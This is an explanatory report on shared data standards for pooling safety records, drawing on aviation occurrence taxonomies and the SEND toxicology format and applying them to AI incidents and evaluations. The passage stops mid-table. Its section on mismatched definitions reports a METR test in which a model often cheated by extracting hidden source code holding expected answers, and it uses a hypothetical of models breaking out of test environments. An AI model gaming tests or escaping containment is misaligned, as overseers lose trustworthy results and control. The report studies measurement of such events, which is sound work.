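# Common data standards for pooling safety data across rival firms

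## Why pooled safety records must mean the same thing

Pooling safety data means combining records from several organisations and analysing them together. The records may describe accidents, near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not) or test results. Competitors who pool data usually work from a data standard, which sets out agreed definitions, a record layout and permitted terms. The standard lets analysts count entries from rival firms as observations of the same kind of event or result.

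Drug companies and airlines both have standards of this kind. The Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data (SEND) is a format for the results of animal toxicology studies. The US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA's) drug centre has required it since December 2016 and holds more than 10,000 datasets in it, according to *sendigR* (Snyder, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024). In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, runs a joint team with the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, a US body of government and industry. The team writes common taxonomies, which are sets of defined categories for accidents and incidents.

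AI developers, the companies that train AI models, have two kinds of safety record that could be pooled. AI incident reports are accounts of events in which an AI system caused harm or, by some definitions, nearly did. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) describes the AI Incident Database as grouping public reports into incident records. Legislators in the European Union and California have passed laws that require the most serious events to be reported. AI evaluations are tests in which a developer or an outside laboratory runs a model through a set of tasks, using software called a harness to present the tasks and score the answers.

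### Rare events and the rule of three

Competitors pool safety data because the events they most want to prevent are rare, and a single firm sees too few of them to learn much. Severe liver injury from medicines is a well-documented example. FDA's *Drug-Induced Liver Injury* (2009), a guidance document for drug companies, notes that most drugs withdrawn for liver damage had caused death or transplantation in at most about 1 patient in 10,000. A new drug application typically covers 1,000 to 3,000 people. Most companies testing a drug with this risk will therefore finish their trials without seeing one severe case.

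Airlines face the same shortage of data. NBAA, the US trade association for business aviation, tells its members that many operators do not generate enough data to understand their own risks. US airlines have pooled their data since October 2007 through the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began with seven airlines and now includes over 220 operators. According to ASIAS, the MITRE Corporation safeguards the airlines' proprietary data in de-identified form. Since 2010, airlines have been able to compare their own performance with an aggregate norm. In 2014, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted its first safety measures based entirely on ASIAS data, without being prompted by an accident or incident.

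A clean record is weaker evidence than it looks, and simple arithmetic shows by how much. Suppose an event has probability *p* in each test run and the runs are independent. The chance of seeing no event in *n* runs is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the largest *p* that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5% and solve:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ −ln(0.05)/*n* ≈ 3/*n*

If no events occur in *n* independent trials, the upper 95% limit on the rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. The approximation works because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, and ln(0.05) is very nearly −3. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons who were reporting complication rates of zero.

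A developer with 1,000 clean test runs can rule out failure rates above about 0.3%. Five such developers have 5,000 clean runs between them and can rule out rates above about 0.06%.

That second figure limits only the average rate across the five models. If one developer's model fails in 0.3% of runs and the other four never fail, the average is 0.06%. So we learn little more about any one model from the pool than from its own 1,000 runs, unless we have reason to think that the five models fail in similar ways. Airlines often have such a reason, since they fly the same types of aircraft into the same airports, but it is less clear whether AI developers have one.

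The FDA uses the rule of three to limit the likely rate of severe liver injury by applying it to a milder event that predicts such injury. Damage to liver cells together with raised bilirubin, with no other explanation, leads to severe injury in roughly one case in ten. If a company finds no such case in 3,000 "well-observed" subjects, it can conclude with 95% confidence that the true rate of these cases is at most 1 in 1,000, which suggests a rate of severe injury of at most 1 in 10,000. This is much of the argument for recording near misses as well as disasters. Subjects must be well observed because a subject whose event was missed is counted as having had none.

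AI researchers already use such limits. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) reports an upper limit of 0.00053% on the error rate of models that made no errors on school mathematics problem templates at an evaluation size of one million. The rule of three, which uses 95% confidence, would give 0.0003%. The higher figure matches the same calculation at 99.5% confidence, so two limits can be compared only if both are reported with their confidence levels.

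Very small failure rates matter for AI because of the volume of use. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that behaviour nobody saw during development is likely to become prominent in deployment. A failure with a one-in-a-million chance per prompt would occur about 100 times a day in a service that answers 100 million prompts a day.

The weak assumption is that repeated runs are independent. Broadwater (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing*, gives a model the same prompts many times and treats each response as a separate trial, but warns that shared model state or quirks of the serving system may make the responses correlated. Limits that assume independence would then be too optimistic, because 5,000 runs that mostly repeat one another carry less information than 5,000 different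 ones.

### When two firms count different things

The calculation for the five developers also assumes that they all looked for the same event. Suppose the event is a break-out, in which a model escapes its closed test environment. All five developers report zero break-outs, but four log one only when the model succeeds, while the fifth logs every attempt.

The limit of 0.06% still holds for completed break-outs, because a run without an attempt has no completed break-out either. The limit for attempts goes back to 0.3%, because only the fifth developer's 1,000 runs count as evidence about them. Someone who reads "no break-outs in 5,000 runs" cannot tell which limit applies.

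The problem gets worse once events occur. If the fifth developer logs ten unsuccessful attempts and the other four log nothing, the pooled rate is 10 in 5,000, or 0.2%. That is too high for a rate of completed break-outs, since nobody saw one. It is probably too low for a rate of attempts, since the fifth developer saw them in 1% of its runs and the other four may have had attempts they never logged.

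A recent test of an OpenAI model shows how much a definition can change a result. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR normally marks cheating attempts as failures, which gave a horizon of about 11.3 hours. Discarding those attempts gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. METR considers none of the three figures robust. Still, two laboratories with different rules on cheating could have used the same runs to publish figures that differed by a factor of more than twenty.

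Safety tests have the same problem, though it is less obvious. Broadwater counts every response not labeled "safe and coherent" as a failure, so gibberish counts alongside harmful advice. A laboratory that counted only harmful advice could find a lower failure rate in the same responses.

### Why more data does not help

Statisticians split the error of an estimate into two parts:

mean squared error = variance + bias²

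Variance is the scatter in an estimate that comes from chance, and it shrinks as data accumulate. For a rate *p* estimated from *N* independent runs, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*)/*N*. Bias is the difference between the true value and the value the estimate settles on in the long run. Bias that comes from differing definitions does not depend on *N*.

Suppose the five developers' models all complete a break-out in 0.1% of runs and attempt one, successfully or not, in 1%. The aim is to estimate the 0.1%. If one developer counts attempts while the other four count completed break-outs, and all five contribute equal numbers of runs, the pooled figure settles at (4 × 0.1% + 1%)/5, or 0.28%. The bias of 0.18 percentage points remains however many runs they add.

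| Record | Error from chance (percentage points) | Error from definitions (percentage points) | Total error (percentage points) | Matched runs of equal accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One developer, 1,000 runs, completed break-outs only | 0.100 | 0 | 0.100 | 1,000 |
| Five developers, 5,000 runs, one definition | 0.045 | 0 | 0.045 | 5,000 |
| Five developers, 5,000 runs, one counts attempts | 0.075 | 0.180 | 0.195 | about 260 |
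| Five developers, 500,000 runs, one counts attempts | 0.007 | 0.180 | 0.180 | about 310 |

The total is the square root of the mean squared error. The last column is based on an idea from *Missing data as data*, which defines the effective sample size of a biased dataset as the size of a simple random sample that would be equally accurate. With these invented but plausible numbers, half a million mismatched runs give an estimate about as accurate as 310 matched ones would. Each of the four developers that count completed break-outs would get a more accurate estimate from its own 1,000 runs than from the pool.

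This has happened with real survey data. *Exploring the Big Data Paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* compares two surveys of COVID-19 vaccine uptake in India, from May to September 2021, with figures from the country's vaccination portal. The larger survey, with a median of 25,000 responses, erred by 37% on average, while the smaller, with 2,700, erred by 14%. The bias came from who responded rather than from differing definitions, but the arithmetic is the same. The larger survey also had narrower confidence intervals, which made its estimates look more certain even though they were less accurate.

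### What has to match

An analyst can remove the bias in the break-out example if the fifth developer's log includes which attempts succeeded. Whether the log includes this depends on how the developers keep their records. Five features of those records have to match.

The reporting threshold decides whether an event becomes a record. If one office logs every stumble on the stairs and another logs only falls that need a doctor, the more careful office will look more dangerous. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) found the same split among definitions of an AI incident. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, while the EU's AI Act limits "serious incident" to harm that has occurred. A mismatch in thresholds is the hardest kind to repair afterwards, because firms cannot reclassify events they never recorded.

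Pooled records also need shared categories for events. If two households compare what they spend on food, but one files restaurant meals under food and the other under going out, the comparison fails even though each set of accounts is in order. Sidhu and colleagues describe how some AI incident taxonomies sort events by technical cause and others by the harm that followed. Both are useful, but nobody can add a count by cause to a count by harm.

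Pooled safety records need a shared schema, which fixes the fields in each record and the type of value each field holds. They also need a controlled vocabulary, a managed list of terms that gives each finding one name. A grocer who merges stock lists from a British and an American shop will find courgettes in one and zucchini in the other, along with a delivery dated 03/04 that could have come in April or March. Such differences can have large effects on results. Snyder and colleagues looked for the finding "cellularity, increased" in 873 control animals, which are left untreated for comparison, and found 6 cases in the lung and 21 in the spleen under that exact term. They then used a mapping, a table that translates one set of terms into another, to bring variant and narrower terms under the same name. This raised the counts to 56 in the lung and 24 in the spleen, reversing which organ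 had more cases.

Context fields record the conditions under which a result or event arose. In the FDA's animal data, liver necrosis appears in 2% of untreated male rats at the age when one-month studies end, and in about 8% of the older rats typical of six-month studies. One case in a treated group is therefore stronger evidence that the treatment caused harm in the shorter study than in the longer one, but an analyst needs the animals' ages to know that. For AI tests, the conditions include the wording of the instructions, which METR believes can influence how often a model cheats.

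Exposure, the amount of activity in which an event could have occurred, is the denominator of a rate. Ten incident reports from a developer are alarming if its model held ten thousand conversations, but much less alarming if it held ten billion. The unit of exposure also matters: the FDA asks drug companies to report liver abnormalities per subject or per subject-year, and preferably both, because many drugs seem to need a minimum period of exposure before injury appears.

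## How aviation sorts accidents and incidents into shared categories

ICAO keeps the world's shared record of air accidents in its Accident/Incident Data Reporting (ADREP) system. States report each event, classify it by severity, describe it using ADREP's lists of permitted terms, and assign it to categories such as "runway excursion". Airlines pool their own data in separate programmes, which needed a good deal of standardisation that the accident categories do not provide.

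### Accident, serious incident or incident

The reporting threshold comes from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, the treaty that established ICAO. According to ICAO (2023), the annex requires the state where an accident or serious incident happened to notify ICAO and send it reports of the investigation.

An event counts as an accident only if it happens between the time anyone boards an aircraft intending to fly and the time all such people have got off. Under the injury test in SKYbrary's *Occurrence Class Taxonomy*, an article in an online aviation safety reference, someone must die or be seriously injured from being in the aircraft, from direct contact with any part of it, or from direct exposure to jet blast.

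Damage can also make an event an accident. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) investigates air accidents in Australia, and its *Occurrence category taxonomy and terminology* describes the damage test it has used since January 2023. The damage must weaken the aircraft or impair the way it flies, and must normally require major repair or replacement of the affected part. Engine failure does not count, nor does damage to a single engine, a wing tip or a tyre. An event is also an accident if the aircraft is missing.

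Annex 13 has described a serious incident as one whose circumstances indicate that an accident nearly occurred. An incident is anything else in the operation of an aircraft that affects or could affect safety. The same mistake by a crew may therefore lead to an accident or an incident, depending on luck.

Small changes to these definitions can alter the statistics. Until the end of 2022, Australia's definition of an accident included the destruction of, or serious damage to, any property. If an aircraft wrecked a parked car and only dented its own wing tip, the event counted as an accident under the old rule, but it would not now. European governments have also been concerned about the damage test. EU Monitor's *Common European Papers in view of ICAO's Accident Investigation and Prevention* summarises a proposal to clarify it, so that the accident data for each aircraft type would match the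 accidents that happened.

States have had more trouble telling serious incidents from ordinary ones, a distinction that determines whether they have to report an event to ICAO. ICAO's *Updates on Annex 13 and Doc 9756 Amendments* (2021) acknowledges the difficulty and describes a flow chart that ICAO added to Annex 13 to help states decide.

### What an ADREP record contains

The class shows how serious an occurrence was, and other fields describe what happened. ICAO publishes lists of permitted values for these fields. An event is something that happened during the occurrence, such as an engine failure, and the event phase is the stage of flight when it happened. Descriptive factors describe what was present or went wrong, and explanatory factors give the reasons, including human ones. Other lists cover injury level, aircraft damage, weight group and type of operation.

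These lists are controlled vocabularies published in dated editions. SKYbrary's *ICAO ADREP* names the editions that ECCAIRS, the European incident database system, uses with ADREP. The lists of events, phases and factors all carry the same version number and the date 17 September 2010. An analyst can use the version number and date to tell which edition of a term a coder used.

For the yearly check of accident data, ICAO's Asia-Pacific office proposed that states fill in a shorter form, a spreadsheet with 17 columns. The columns include the class, flight phase, category, damage and injuries, along with the aircraft's details and a short narrative. None are for explanatory factors, so the reasons for an accident would have to go in the narrative, where they are much harder to count.

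### How a category is built

A joint team from ICAO and the Commercial Aviation Safety Team writes the occurrence categories. Its members come from airlines, manufacturers, pilot associations, regulators and accident investigation boards. ICAO's *Aviation Occurrence Categories* (2017) lists 36 categories, including "other" for events that fit nowhere else and "unknown" for events with too little information.

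Each category has a name, a short code, a definition and usage notes. The definition is usually one sentence long. The notes give examples, exclude events that belong in other categories and explain when to add a second category. Without the notes, coders could dispute how to classify many accidents.

The category "controlled flight into or toward terrain" (CFIT), for example, covers collisions and near collisions in flight with the ground, water or an obstacle, provided nothing indicates a loss of control. A typical case is a crew that descends into a hillside in cloud with the aircraft working normally. The notes include crews misled by visual illusions but exclude several similar events, such as a crop duster hitting a power line while spraying, which belongs under low-altitude operations, and a pilot's suicide, which belongs under security.

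Controlled flight into terrain (CFIT) includes near collisions, but the definition does not give a distance for "near". Two states could both apply the definition correctly and still record different numbers of near collisions, because their pilots disagree about how close an aircraft must come before they should report it.

Loss of control in flight (LOC-I) includes stalls, and coders add a second code if ice contributed. If a mechanical failure makes the aircraft uncontrollable, they record only the failure. If the failure left the aircraft flyable but the crew then lost control, they record both the failure and LOC-I. The LOC-I count therefore understates how often crews lost control, because it excludes aircraft that a failure made uncontrollable.

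A runway excursion (RE) is defined as "a veer off or overrun off the runway surface" during take-off or landing. Unlike LOC-I, the RE code applies whatever the cause. If a tyre bursts on landing and the aircraft runs onto the grass, coders assign one code for the failed component and another for the excursion. The RE count should therefore include every known excursion, which makes it easier to interpret than the LOC-I count.

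ICAO allows several codes per event because its main purpose is prevention, and it wants investigators to record every relevant element. Allowing several codes also addresses a problem that affects AI incident taxonomies, some of which sort events by cause and others by harm. The aviation categories include both causes, such as icing, and outcomes, such as fire after impact, and one accident can have both. As a result, adding up the category totals counts some accidents more than once.

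### Coding one accident

On 16 January 2006 a contract mechanic in El Paso, Texas, died while looking for the source of an engine oil leak as two pilots ran the engine. The US transport department's internal auditor describes the accident briefly (DOT Office of Inspector General, 2009). The codes below come from applying the published definitions to that description, so an official coder with the full investigation file might choose different ones.

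| Field | Code | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Class | Accident | A person died, and the auditor calls it a fatal accident |
| Injury level | Fatal | One death |
| Event phase | Standing | The pilots were running the engine for a check, before any taxiing or take-off |
| Events | Engine oil leak, then fatal injury to a ground worker | The order in which they happened |
| Descriptive factors | Engine running during maintenance | The hazard present at the time |
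| Explanatory factors | Left for the investigators | They would cover why the mechanic was working near a running engine |
| First category | Ground handling (RAMP) | The notes include events that happen during servicing |
| Second category | Powerplant failure or malfunction (SCF-PP) | An oil leak is a malfunction of an engine component |

The mechanic's death counts as an accident only if someone had boarded the aircraft with the intention of flying. The auditor's wording suggests that the event met the definition.

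Coders could disagree about the second category. One might include the oil leak because it led to the engine run and ICAO wants every relevant element recorded. Another might leave it out because the leak itself hurt nobody. If two states settled such cases differently, one would appear to have more fatal engine failures than the other. A shared list of categories reduces such disagreements but doesn't eliminate them.

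### How ICAO checks the codes

ICAO has one group, the Occurrence Validation Study Group, review everyone's codes. The group began in 2001 under another name and took its present name in 2020. In 2021 it had about 17 members from states and regional bodies, eight from international organisations, eight from manufacturers, including Boeing and Airbus, and 11 from ICAO. It deals with aeroplanes with a maximum take-off weight above 5,700 kg.

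The group starts its review by teleconference in the middle of the year and finishes at a meeting the following February. Members check the class and category of each event that states reported for the previous year. They also add accidents and serious incidents that states did not report, and then have four weeks to verify these with the state where each one happened. The group reviews accidents coded "unknown" again when an investigation produces more information.

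The additions seem to be a large part of the work. The 2021 paper by ICAO's Asia-Pacific office found that direct reports of incidents from states were "very rare". Most of the group's data on incidents and serious incidents came from manufacturers, international organisations, the press and social media. The office thought states were slow to report because they took a long time to decide whether an incident was serious.

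The consistency of ICAO's dataset probably depends as much on this group as on the written definitions. A single panel can apply the same reading of "serious incident" to Japan and Fiji, which dozens of separate offices might not manage. But the panel can only classify events it learns about, and crashes make the news far more reliably than near misses. ICAO gives no figures for how often the group changes a state's code, so it is hard to judge how much disagreement the review corrects.

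### Why Australia chose a simpler scheme

The joint team does not expect governments to replace their existing systems at once, and offers its taxonomies as "target" definitions for organisations planning new systems. ATSB follows the general structure of ADREP but has its own list of categories, on the principle that a fairly simple coding scheme greatly improves data quality. This is plausible, since a coder with fewer similar options has fewer chances to pick the wrong one, though ATSB does not present it as a measured result.

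The ATSB includes a category only for events that people report often or that are rare but important. It arranges the categories in three levels. The top level has six groups: operational, technical, airspace, infrastructure, environment and consequential events. "Hard landing", for example, belongs to "aircraft control", which belongs to "operational". Analysts can therefore add up the detailed categories to get totals for the broader groups. If a category could belong to several top-level groups, the ATSB puts it in the one where it is most common.

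Because of this simplicity, the ATSB's categories match the international ones only loosely. The ATSB has one category for loss of control in the air or on the ground, while ICAO has a separate code for each. The ATSB category also includes significant difficulty in controlling the aircraft. An analyst could use the flight phase field to separate the Australian cases into air and ground, but would still have to decide how to treat those in which the aircraft was only difficult to control.

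A less obvious mismatch concerns flights into cloud under rules that require pilots to see where they are going. The ATSB records any such flight. ICAO's nearest category covers only unintended ones, and only if the pilot was not qualified, or the aircraft not equipped, to fly on instruments. To convert the Australian records, an analyst would need to know the pilot's qualifications and the aircraft's equipment. Australia could therefore seem to have more of these events than a country that uses ICAO's definition, even if Australian pilots flew into cloud no more often.

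SKYbrary's *Aviation Safety Performance Reports and Statistics* (2025) warns readers to keep in mind which taxonomy any set of safety statistics is based on. The cloud example shows why, since the labels barely indicate the difference.

### Why airlines needed more than shared categories

These taxonomies helped make competitors' accident records comparable, since analysts can group the accidents of different airlines under the same definitions. But most airlines have too few accidents to learn much from comparing them. They have many more events such as hard landings and unstable approaches, and a shared category may not be enough to make those records comparable.

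The ATSB's category for unstable approaches covers approaches that a crew continues in breach of the airline's own criteria for a stable one. Suppose one airline requires a stable approach by 1,000 feet and another by 500 feet. If a crew from each airline flew the same approach, stable from 700 feet, only the first airline would have an event to report. The stricter airline would look worse even though both had used the category correctly.

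MITRE's *Achieving Global Safety Data Aggregation and Processing* (2021) argues that organisations need common data standards to share data. Developing these can take a lot of work, as the US archives that preceded ASIAS show. Chidester (2007) audited those archives for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, in *Voluntary Aviation Safety Information-Sharing Process*. NASA had built one archive for data that aircraft record in flight and another for reports that airline staff file voluntarily. Before that, neither kind of data had a standard file format for exchange.

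For the flight data, the work went roughly as follows:

1. A working group agreed on a list of parameters, meaning recorded values such as altitude and airspeed.
2. Two suppliers of flight-data systems and NASA's main contractor agreed on a common file format.
3. Experts set limits for plausible values, and the software marked anything beyond them as bad data.
4. The software calculated further standard parameters, such as measures of the aircraft's energy, in the same way for every airline.

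Analysts could then apply one event definition to every airline's flights. An analyst wrote the definition on a central server, which sent it to a server on each airline's premises. Each airline's server searched that airline's flights and returned a list of matches. The central server merged the lists without revealing which airline a flight came from. The analyst's definition replaced each airline's own criteria for a stable approach. The airlines kept their raw data and a log of every search.

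The result was still incomplete. Aircraft did not have to record every parameter on the list, and a search could not include aircraft that lacked a value it needed, so it might cover only the better-equipped part of the fleet. The archive also removed most identifying details, including the time of day, to protect airlines and crews. This would have made it hard for an analyst to check whether an event was more common at night.

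Chidester found that the archive had most of the functions the industry had asked for, and that by April 2006 it held data from over 200,000 flights by five airlines. This tested whether the software worked, which is an easier test to pass than whether the results were comparable.

ASIAS kept the same basic arrangement. Melby (2009) describes over 4 million flight records in a common format, still stored on the airlines' own servers. Flight Safety Foundation (2009) lists 22 airlines participating in August 2009, including rivals such as American, Delta and United.

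One of the first uses of the pooled data was to study controlled flight into terrain, a problem identified by its accident category. ASIAS completed a study of cockpit terrain warnings in 2008, which led the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to adopt three safety measures the following year. Because the study used automatic warnings, analysts largely did not have to decide how close to terrain an aircraft must come to count as a near collision, although different versions of the warning equipment may sound at different points.

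The International Air Transport Association (IATA), the airlines' trade body, does more of the analysis centrally. IATA's *Flight Data eXchange (FDX)* describes how airlines upload raw recorder files and IATA runs the same pre-defined analysis on a sample of the flights. The analysis uses limits broad enough to suit many kinds of operator, so they cannot replace the tighter limits that each airline bases on its own procedures. An airline can compare itself with others that fly similar aircraft or in the same region, but may still need its own monitoring to find breaches of its own rules.

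Written reports are harder to standardise, because an analyst cannot recalculate what a pilot chose to write down. For the US archive of staff reports, a working group settled on 82 primary and 466 secondary fields, covering who was involved (without names), when and where the event happened, what kind of event it was and what contributed to it. Airlines could adopt this master list or convert their existing records to it, and the project team prepared mappings for six airline and supplier formats. Chidester's audit does not mention ICAO's occurrence categories, although some of the event types, such as runway incursion, have the same names.

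IATA also uses a separate taxonomy for incident reports. According to The Aviator's *IATA's IDX program wins prestigious Grand Prix 2025 award*, IATA's incident database has more than 1.5 million reports from over 292 organisations, and software assigns the categories automatically. Using the same software should mean that every airline's reports are treated alike, whereas separate offices might treat them differently. The software cannot remove differences in what each airline's staff choose to report.

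## How the SEND format makes animal studies comparable

Unreported events trouble toxicologists less than airlines, because a study's plan specifies in advance which animals and organs they will examine. But two laboratories can find the same damage in the same kind of liver and record it in different words. SEND gives every observation a fixed place in the dataset and gives many of them a standard name, though the fixed places have worked better than the standard names.

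### What a toxicology study produces

Drug companies test new drugs on animals before testing the drugs on people. *Hurdles and signposts on the road to virtual control groups*, a case study of how anaesthesia affects electrolyte levels in rats, describes the usual design. Toxicologists give groups of animals different doses of the drug, while a control group gets none. They weigh the animals, test their blood and urine, and examine their organs and tissues under a microscope. Then they compare each dosed group with the controls.

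These groups can be small, with perhaps ten rats in each. If 2% of healthy rats have some lesion, a control group of ten will contain no cases about 82% of the time. A toxicologist who sees the lesion in one dosed rat and in none of the controls has therefore learned little from the controls. Partly for this reason, laboratories keep records of control animals from earlier studies, since a few thousand animals give a much better idea of how often the lesion occurs without dosing. Rival companies can build a larger collection together than any of them has alone, if a search for the lesion finds it in everyone's records.

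### One table for each kind of observation

The Clinical Data Interchange Standards Consortium (CDISC) publishes SEND. The *Standard for Exchange of Nonclinical Data Implementation Guide*, version 3.1.1 (2021), contains the current rules for general toxicology studies. It followed version 3.0 in 2011 and version 3.1 in 2016.

SEND splits a study into tables called domains. SAS's *CDISC SEND 3.0*, part of a software company's documentation, lists 28 of them with 563 columns in all. These are some of the main ones:

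| Code | Domain | What a row records |
|---|---|---|
| TS | Trial summary | One fact about the whole study, such as how the animals received the drug |
| DM | Demographics | One animal |
| EX | Exposure | One dose, or one period of unchanged dosing |
| BW | Body weights | One weighing of one animal |
| LB | Laboratory test results | One result, such as a liver enzyme level |
| MA | Macroscopic findings | Something seen with the naked eye after death |
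| MI | Microscopic findings | Something seen in one tissue under the microscope |

The 563 columns are easier to learn than they might seem. PHUSE, a volunteer-run non-profit that works on data standards for the life sciences, explains that most column names consist of the domain's two-letter code and a suffix for the concept. The suffix DTC means a date and time, so BWDTC is when someone weighed the animal. The suffix TEST means the name of a test in every table that uses it, so a programmer who has learned to read one table of findings can read most of another.

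Further tables set out the planned design. They are necessary because laboratories define "group" differently. Some put all the high-dose animals in one group, including those whose blood they sample only to measure drug levels. Others keep the blood-sampling animals separate. SEND uses "arm" for a planned sequence of treatment and "set" for animals that differ from the rest in any way that matters to the study, including housing. The blood-sampling animals can belong to the same arm as the other high-dose animals but to a different set, so an analyst can leave them out.

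### A row from the microscopic findings table

The row below is invented but uses SEND's column names. It records slight liver damage in a rat. The table lists the columns vertically so that each can have an explanation beside it.

| Column | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| STUDYID | ABC-123 | The study |
| DOMAIN | MI | The table this row belongs to |
| USUBJID | ABC-123_401 | The animal |
| MISEQ | 57 | A number that identifies the row |
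| MISPEC | LIVER | The tissue |
| MIORRES | Necrosis, hepatocellular, minimal | The finding as the pathologist recorded it |
| MISTRESC | NECROSIS | The finding in standard terms |
| MISEV | MINIMAL | How severe it was |
| MIDTC | 2026-03-12 | When the laboratory collected the tissue |

The row doesn't give the rat's sex or dose, so an analyst uses the animal's identifier, ABC-123_401, to look them up in the demographics and exposure tables. This way the laboratory doesn't have to re-enter the same facts for every tissue, but a gap in the demographics table can make a search of the microscopic findings unreliable.

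SEND also has a table for linking records. A technician may feel a lump in a living animal, a pathologist may see it again after death, and the microscope may show that it is a tumour. The table links these records so that an analyst can see they describe one lump. According to PHUSE, the table is only for known relationships of this kind. If the study director later decides that some odd behaviour probably came from a change in the blood, that judgement belongs in the analysis, not in the table. SEND is stricter here than aviation's ADREP system, which gives investigators a list of explanatory factors to choose from.

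The tissue, the standard finding and the severity come from controlled vocabularies. Some of SEND's lists are closed, so a laboratory has to use a listed term. Others are extensible, so a laboratory may add a term if none fits. Pathologists would probably find it hard to work without this freedom, because they sometimes see things that a list's writers did not foresee. But it also lets two laboratories invent different names for the same lesion. The National Cancer Institute (2026), which publishes the lists, notes that it will add terms on an ongoing basis and in response to requests. Studies from 2017 and 2026 may therefore use different terms for the same finding because the better term did not exist in 2017.

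Two other files accompany the tables. The define file lists the tables and columns, the type of value in each column and the vocabulary it uses. Software can read it before opening the data. The reviewer's guide is for people, and the company uses it to explain its choices and any oddities in the data. PHUSE's *Nonclinical Study Data Reviewer's Guide*, a project to improve the template, describes the guide as a recommended part of a submission. Someone searching thousands of studies at once will not read every guide, so an explanation that appears only there does little to help with pooling.

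The layout leaves some choices open as well. SEND standardises the names of units but lets laboratories choose which units to use. One laboratory can report blood glucose in milligrams per decilitre and another in millimoles per litre, so the same sample would appear as about 100 in one file and 5.5 in the other. Both files follow the rules, but an average of the two columns would be meaningless. If a rat gets the same dose every day for 28 days, the company can record this in the exposure table as one row or 28, so a program that counts rows to count doses will be wrong for about half of the companies. Neither difference is hard to deal with, because the files contain the units and the dates. Differences in vocabulary are harder, because no formula converts one pathologist's word into another's.

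### What companies donate and what they get back

The FDA can search all the SEND datasets that companies submit to it, but it cannot release them because it received them in confidence. A company ordinarily sees only its own studies and the little that others have published. *Toxicology & Background Control Data Sharing Initiative*, a page by the drug industry group TransCelerate, acknowledges that regulators tend to have a better view of the data than companies do.

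TransCelerate's subsidiary BioCelerate runs a pool for its members on a platform called DataCelerate. Sharing is voluntary, according to TransCelerate's *What Is DataCelerate®?*, and only member companies have access. A donation works like this:

1. A company chooses a study and uploads it, as SEND tables if it has them or as a PDF report if the study is too old.
2. For SEND tables, software removes identifying details and converts terms to common ones.
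3. Other members can search the study, view it and download it, down to the results for single animals.

The donor does not have to disclose the drug's chemical structure. In *DataCelerate Harmonizes Data, Unifies Companies During Drug Development*, Ross (2018) interviewed the project's leader, Mike Graziano of Bristol-Myers Squibb, when five companies were using the platform. Graziano said he used to avoid such projects because he thought his own approach was better than everyone else's and did not want to share it. He also said the project's value would depend on how much data companies contributed.

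Members mainly hope to learn whether a drug harms an organ because of its target, the molecule in the body that it acts on, or because of something specific to its chemistry. If acting on the target causes the harm, any drug that does so may cause the same damage, but if the drug's chemistry is the cause, chemists can try a different compound.

TransCelerate's *How Shionogi and Bristol Myers Squibb Leverage Data Sharing* (2021) describes how two companies used pooled data to investigate whether a drug's target was responsible for its toxicity. Shionogi, a Japanese drug company, searched the pool by pharmacological class and found two studies of drugs that acted on an enzyme it was interested in. Its own data brought the total to four studies, all of which showed damage to the adrenal glands. Bristol Myers Squibb compared one of its compounds with another company's compound for the same target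 across six studies, and found that the two compounds harmed similar organs. Both companies took the results as a sign that the target was responsible.

This is a reasonable inference if the compounds are chemically different. Two drugs with nearly the same structure could cause the same damage for chemical reasons, and a company that can't see the other drug's structure may be unable to rule this out. The option to withhold structures probably persuaded some companies to take part, but it weakens the comparison they most wanted to make. The examples also come from TransCelerate's own publicity, and neither describes a decision that later human trials confirmed.

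The pool seems to have been sparse, at least in its early years. BioCelerate reported in June 2019 that nearly 80% of its studies were in SEND format and that it had identified eight targets in the database. The pool held more than one compound for only two of them, so members couldn't compare compounds for the other six. By March 2021 BioCelerate had seven member companies.

Anyone can inspect a small sample of what members donate. *Data for: Cross study analyses of SEND data* (2025) contains four de-identified studies, in which laboratories gave each of two compounds to rats and to dogs for a month. The companies removed proprietary details and labelled the compounds "A" and "B", but disclosed that both have the same target. The accompanying analysis scores each dosed group against the controls in its own study, so that a difference between two laboratories' controls is not mistaken for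 a difference between drugs. It found possible target-related effects on the liver, kidneys and blood-forming organs. Users can change the scoring weights, so two toxicologists can get different profiles from the same four studies.

Data from control animals are easier to share than data from dosed ones. *The eTRANSAFE Project on Translational Safety Assessment through Integrative Knowledge Management* reports that each company in another data-sharing project set its own confidentiality rules. The most sensitive information was the chemical structure, the target or disease, and in some cases particular toxic effects, especially rare ones. All the companies were willing to share control data without restriction, because nobody can trace a control animal's results to a secret compound.

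If companies hold back studies with rare and embarrassing findings, the pooled rate of those findings among dosed animals will be too low. Companies have no such motive to hold back data on control animals, so background rates are safer to take from a pool like BioCelerate's. Snyder and colleagues built their software to calculate these rates.

### One case of liver necrosis in ten rats

The software, sendigR, copies SEND files into a database without changing them. To find a background rate, a toxicologist narrows the database down step by step:

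1. Choose the studies, by design and start date.
2. Keep only the control animals.
3. Keep those of the right sex, species and strain that were dosed by the right route.
4. Fetch the microscopic findings for these animals.
5. Keep the findings from animals of the right age.
6. Work out what share of the animals had the lesion.

Snyder and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary one-month study of male rats, with ten controls and ten rats each at a low, middle and high dose. One high-dose rat has liver necrosis, meaning dead liver tissue, and no other rat does. The toxicologists want to know whether the drug caused it.

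The background rate in the FDA's data is about 2% at the age when one-month studies end (60 to 120 days) and about 8% when six-month studies end (220 to 280 days). If each rat has probability *p* of necrosis without the drug, the chance of at least one case among ten is 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰:

| Cases among ten high-dose rats | Chance if the background rate is 2% | Chance if the background rate is 8% |
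|---|---|---|
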